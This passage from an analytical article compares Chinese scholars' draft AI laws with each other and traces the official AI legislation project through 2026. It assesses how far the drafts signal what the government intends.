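| Regulator | A new national AI office | Existing departments, with a coordinating mechanism |
| Liability | A company that breached its duties pays unless it proves it was not at fault (version 1.0) | Ordinary AI: a provider that breached its duties pays. Critical AI: the provider pays unless it proves it was not at fault |
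| Training data | Fair use and statutory licences (version 2.0) | Free use under three conditions, with sources marked |

Zhou Hui defended the permit list in the symposium by arguing that unclear risk categories would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. This is a fair criticism of Article 50, but the contents of the negative list are just as unknown. Zhou's version 2.0 also limits registration to providers with more than a certain number of users, which removes much of the burden on small companies. The main difference is who bears the risk while the regulator decides. A company with a listed product has to wait under the Model AI Law, while under the CUPL draft hospitals may already be using the model.

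Registration may become burdensome in practice. McLellan and colleagues report that Chinese regulators already treat the filing of generative AI models more like licensing, and accept a filing only once they are satisfied that the model is safe. A regulator could use its Article 53 power to request "additional materials" in the same way.

Zhou wanted a single regulator, whereas Cheng preferred to leave room for later changes in how the government organises itself. But Cheng reported that companies could not tell where the assessment of large models ended and ethics review began. The CUPL draft does little to resolve this confusion. Its coordinating mechanism can help set common rules, but Article 58 does not expressly let it overrule a ministry.

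Wang and colleagues call the CUPL draft pro-innovation. That is true of its rules on entering the market, which are easier on companies than the Model AI Law's, but its liability rules are mostly harder on them. Once a claimant has shown a breach, Article 85 gives a provider of ordinary AI no defence that it was not at fault, whereas the Model AI Law allows one. For critical AI, the claimant need not show a breach. However, the CUPL draft exempts companies that release free, open-source AI from liability outright, while version 2.0 of the Model AI Law would reduce or waive their liability under certain conditions.

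The drafts are closer on training data. Zhou proposes fair use alongside a statutory licence, which lets developers use a work without permission but normally requires payment. The later proposal that MLex describes concentrates on fair use for open-source models, whereas Article 24 also covers commercial models.

### After March 2024

The CUPL group does not seem to have published a revised version. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, relies on a copy collected in October 2024 and still gives March as the date of the proposal. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"), Zhang (2024) defended the general approach and called for a law of general provisions that promotes development, with the system filled in step by step.

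In the May symposium, the drafters disagreed with other scholars on some points. Han, for example, rejected Hou Dongde's view that the law should cover scientific research as well as product development. Drafters also asked for things that their own text lacks. Cheng wanted simpler filing and lighter duties for small companies. The draft gives these companies help with computing power and data but no general relief from its obligations. Yang Jianjun wanted the law to prevent the social scoring of individuals and the use of AI to detect people's emotions at work or school. The draft permits social scoring within limits and has no specific rule on emotion detection in those settings.

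## How far the drafts show what the government intends

The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work on an AI law, three months before the first scholars' draft came out. Wei does not seem to have commented on the scholars' drafts, but he has reported on the official project since its first year. The project has run for three and a half years without a published draft.

### The official project from 2023 to 2025

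The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the NPCSC. The NPCSC has never been as definite in its own plans. Its five-year plan mentions only the "healthy development" of AI, a phrase repeated in its 2024 plan. NPC Observer (2024) counted 23 titled backup projects in the 2024 plan, but AI was not among them. The plan mentioned AI in a separate sentence about research, which also covered the tax system and internet governance.

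According to Wei (2025), in *Updates on NPC Delegates’ 2024 Legislative Proposals*, the NPC's committee for education and science later called AI legislation a research project in the five-year plan and a backup project in the 2024 plan. Neither label quite matches the plans, which list no AI bill by title. But under either the plans or the committee's labels, the NPCSC did not expect to review an AI bill in 2024.

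Most of what is public about the drafting comes from this committee's replies to delegates. In 2023, a group led by Fang Lan asked for a law to protect human rights and regulate the ethics of AI. The committee replied that State Council agencies were doing preliminary research, particularly on privacy and liability for harm (Wei, 2024, *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023*). It promised to urge the agencies to study and include the group's ideas. A year later, a group led by Fang Yan asked for a law to protect state secrets and prevent espionage using AI. The committee disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had drawn up a "framework draft".

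The ministry has not published this draft, and it may be little more than an outline. In the same round of reports, other ministries seemed to be further along. The environment ministry had completed a draft law on climate change, and the police ministry was preparing a draft law on detention centres for the State Council to review.

Even those projects have moved slowly. The State Council's 2026 plan, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), still lists the detention centre law as in preparation, nine years after the police ministry published a first draft. The climate law is not in the plan, although the new environmental code was due to cover part of its subject. A framework draft is therefore weak evidence that a bill is close.

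The AI law seemed further off in 2025. In that year's plan, the State Council no longer named a bill and promised only to "promote the legislative work for AI development", according to Phoebe Zhang's *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean* (2026) in the South China Morning Post. The NPCSC's work report that March scheduled 34 bills, which Wei (2025) lists by name in *Chinese Legislature’s Preliminary Agenda for 2025*. AI came after them, in a promise to "intensify research" on emerging sectors that included big data, autonomous driving and aerospace.

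One of the 34 bills, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, did cover AI. Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported the planned AI provisions in October, and the NPCSC passed the amendment later that month. According to MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the new text supports basic research, key technologies such as algorithms, and AI infrastructure. It is a general statement of policy and does little of what either scholars' draft would do, but it put AI into a national statute without a separate AI law.

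Wei (2026) left the AI law out of his annual survey, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, because the latest committee reports had "no meaningful updates" on it. The framework draft, disclosed about two years ago, is still the latest public information about the law's text.

### The two plans of May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the State Council promised to "accelerate" comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI. Phoebe Zhang reported this as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a comprehensive law. The State Council had announced an AI law three years earlier, though the word "comprehensive" may have been new.

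The promise also has a weak position in the plan, which lists 14 bills for submission to the NPCSC, each with a named drafter, and another 28 in preparation. AI is on neither list and appears only in the introduction, with no title or drafter. The language is stronger than in 2023, but the commitment is arguably weaker, since the 2023 plan at least named a bill. It is also unclear how much a comprehensive law would cover, and it might be quite short, because the same passage promises separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property and supply chains.

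A bill can be missing from one plan and still be moving forward. Wei pointed out to China IP Law Update that the revision of the Trademark Law was missing from the State Council's plan but included in the NPCSC's. The NPCSC's plan, however, lists AI only among its backup projects, Legal Daily reported. An NPCSC spokesperson who previewed the plan in April named more than 30 laws, but not an AI law, according to a translation by Wei (2026) in *NPC Observer Monthly*. In its March work report, the committee had again promised only to "strengthen research", according to China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026).

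The two plans are compatible, since the State Council can hurry its drafters while the NPCSC waits to see what they produce. But only the NPCSC's plan schedules reviews, and it did not include a review of an AI law.

Officials have continued to promise faster work on AI legislation. On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, said the government would accelerate work on the AI law, according to the technology site IT Home. On 3 November, another NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster progress on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, according to the business news outlet Caixin, which noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI. Neither official seems to have given a date.

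These promises came from the NDRC, even though the committee had named the science ministry as lead drafter. The lead drafter may have changed, or the NDRC may just hold more press conferences than the ministry. The State Council's plan doesn't make clear which explanation is right.

The legislature has meanwhile dealt with other matters. In August it reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On 6 November it ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed several laws, none of them on AI, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That same week, a senior prosecutor quoted in China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026) described the AI law as still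 to be advanced. No official draft of it seems to have appeared by early December.

The November session also adopted reports on this year's delegate bills. The framework draft became known through a similar report, so the new ones may contain the next news about it.

If a bill takes the usual ten months or so from first review to passage, the NPCSC would need to begin reviewing an AI law by about May 2027 to pass it before its term ends in March 2028. Its 2027 plan, which should come out next spring, will be a much better guide to whether this is likely than another promise to speed up the legislation.

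### Reasons to treat the drafts as a signal

Scholars' drafts sometimes foreshadow Chinese laws. In his introduction to DigiChina's expert forum on version 1.0 of the Model AI Law, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Graham Webster explained that scholars sometimes write a proposal after the government announces a law. Some of these proposals feed directly into the official work, and their influence is visible when the legislature publishes its own draft for comment.

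The scholars who drafted the AI laws are well placed to influence legislation. The Model AI Law's later drafters include government advisers, and its first version came with a note offering it as a reference for legislative work. The CUPL group had lawmaking experience, and Global Times wrote that its draft "could potentially shape" the coming law. Hunter Dorwart went further in the DigiChina forum, calling version 1.0 of the Model AI Law an important window into the approach that policymakers may take.

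Officials are more likely to read a draft by an experienced scholar, but the scholar's experience does not show whether officials agree with the draft. A scholar who advises the government may publish a draft because officials are still debating the issue.

Agreement between the drafts is better evidence of what the government intends than the standing of their authors. Both drafts distinguish developers from providers, allow some training on copyrighted works, permit supervised trials under lighter rules, and treat companies with good compliance systems more leniently. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law researcher at CASS, asked for some of the same things in a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, including clear rules on training data, separate responsibilities for developers, providers and users, and regulatory sandboxes. An official bill would very likely include at least some of this. Even so, the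 agreement shows what Chinese experts broadly want, and the ministry's drafters could learn that by asking them.

### Reasons for doubt

The drafts differ on some of the most important questions, such as whether to create a national AI office and whether to require permits, so they cannot both reflect what the government intends.

By mid-October 2026, four institutes at Zhejiang University had published a third text, their own expert draft. Academics interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) thought it responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. A second version, published on 7 November, added detail on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, gave examples of the problems it addresses: whether the user must bear the loss if an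 agent orders the wrong takeaway, whether asking an agent to make a payment authorises it to act for the user towards others, and whether the user's consent is enough to let an agent operate a platform's app when the platform refuses.

These questions had much less practical importance when the CUPL draft came out in March 2024. A scholars' draft can go out of date while the official project is on hold. Webster recalled that in the early 2000s a government office asked a team including the CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua to work on a personal information law. The team produced a draft in 2005, but the project then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed too much for the draft to be usable, and little of it is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The office's request gave that team a closer link to the government than anyone has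 documented for the AI drafts.

The science ministry's framework draft is another reason for caution. Two versions of the Model AI Law and the CUPL draft were already public when the committee disclosed the ministry's draft, so the ministry could have borrowed from any of them. It could equally have started from its own research or the existing rules on generative AI, and outsiders cannot check which it did.

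Some experts also doubt that a general law should come soon. Zhi described China's path as legislating field by field first and writing a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi reasoned that AI is used in very different industries, and that a law covering them all could end up as empty principles. Court cases and local rules could supply experience in the meantime. Zhi and Zhou Hui both work at CASS, so the Model AI Law is hardly an agreed position even there.

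The official record since 2025 fits Zhi's account fairly well. The legislature put AI provisions into the Cybersecurity Law and is considering adding a chapter on autonomous vehicles to the traffic law. The state-run magazine *Outlook*, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), described local AI legislation as exploratory work for later rules on AI safety. If this continues, provisions from the scholars' drafts may appear in several statutes, with few in the general law.

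Statements by legislative officials are a better guide to official thinking than the drafts. Geopolitechs made this point about a conference speech by an NPCSC official named Wang, who would have needed approval from the Legislative Affairs Commission to give it. Scholars need no such approval to publish a draft, although even an approved speech does not commit anyone to a bill. The official was probably Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the commission's research office. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported in April on an article that Wang Hongyu had developed from a 2024 speech, and found both new priorities and earlier policy thinking in it.

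Webster's view fell between these two. He thought the link between version 1.0 and any eventual law was uncertain, but that the draft gave an early indication of how "some influential policy thinkers" were approaching the official project. This seems right, and it applies equally to the CUPL draft. The drafts show which options Chinese experts take seriously and what they object to in each other's proposals, but they are a poor basis for predicting whether China will require permits for AI. Wei might well give them even less weight because they don't commit anybody to do anything. This is an inference from how he reads official documents, which is to look for what they commit somebody to do.

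### How readers mistake the drafts' status

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the CUPL draft, introduces Zhang and colleagues' text as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law that has circulated among legal scholars". This suggests that the government had proposed a law and that scholars were sharing an early copy. The full title, just below, calls it a draft for suggestions from scholars, and the translation lists its academic authors. Someone who quotes only the introduction could easily mistake the text for a government draft.

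The AGORA entry has a similar problem. It marks the CUPL draft as "Proposed", links to an "Official source", and warns that the document has not been enacted and may change. The database seems to apply these labels to every document, but here they make the draft look like a bill before the legislature, when nobody with the power to submit it had done so.

Delegate bills cause a different confusion, because they can be mistaken for proposals by the whole NPC. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* recounts that on 17 June 2025 Legal Daily ran a front-page report that several NPC delegates had proposed an AI law. Nine days later, Werner (2025) attributed the proposal to the whole legislature in an article headlined *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. Delegates submitted 268 legislative bills that year, and by the same reasoning the NPC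 would have proposed all of them.

Werner updated the article that November and correctly attributed the proposal to representatives of the NPC. But the update also claimed that China had "instead" moved to bring AI regulation into its cybersecurity framework, which understated the government's interest in a comprehensive law. About six months later, the State Council promised to accelerate one.

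Translation also makes the government's intentions harder to judge. Phoebe Zhang wrote that AI legislation was on the NPC's list of items "to be reviewed" for a third straight year. The Chinese term for a backup project, *yubei shenyi xiangmu*, does contain the word for review and literally means something like "project in preparation for review". But an English reader would take "to be reviewed" to mean that a review was due within the year, which is nearly the opposite of how Wei defines the term.
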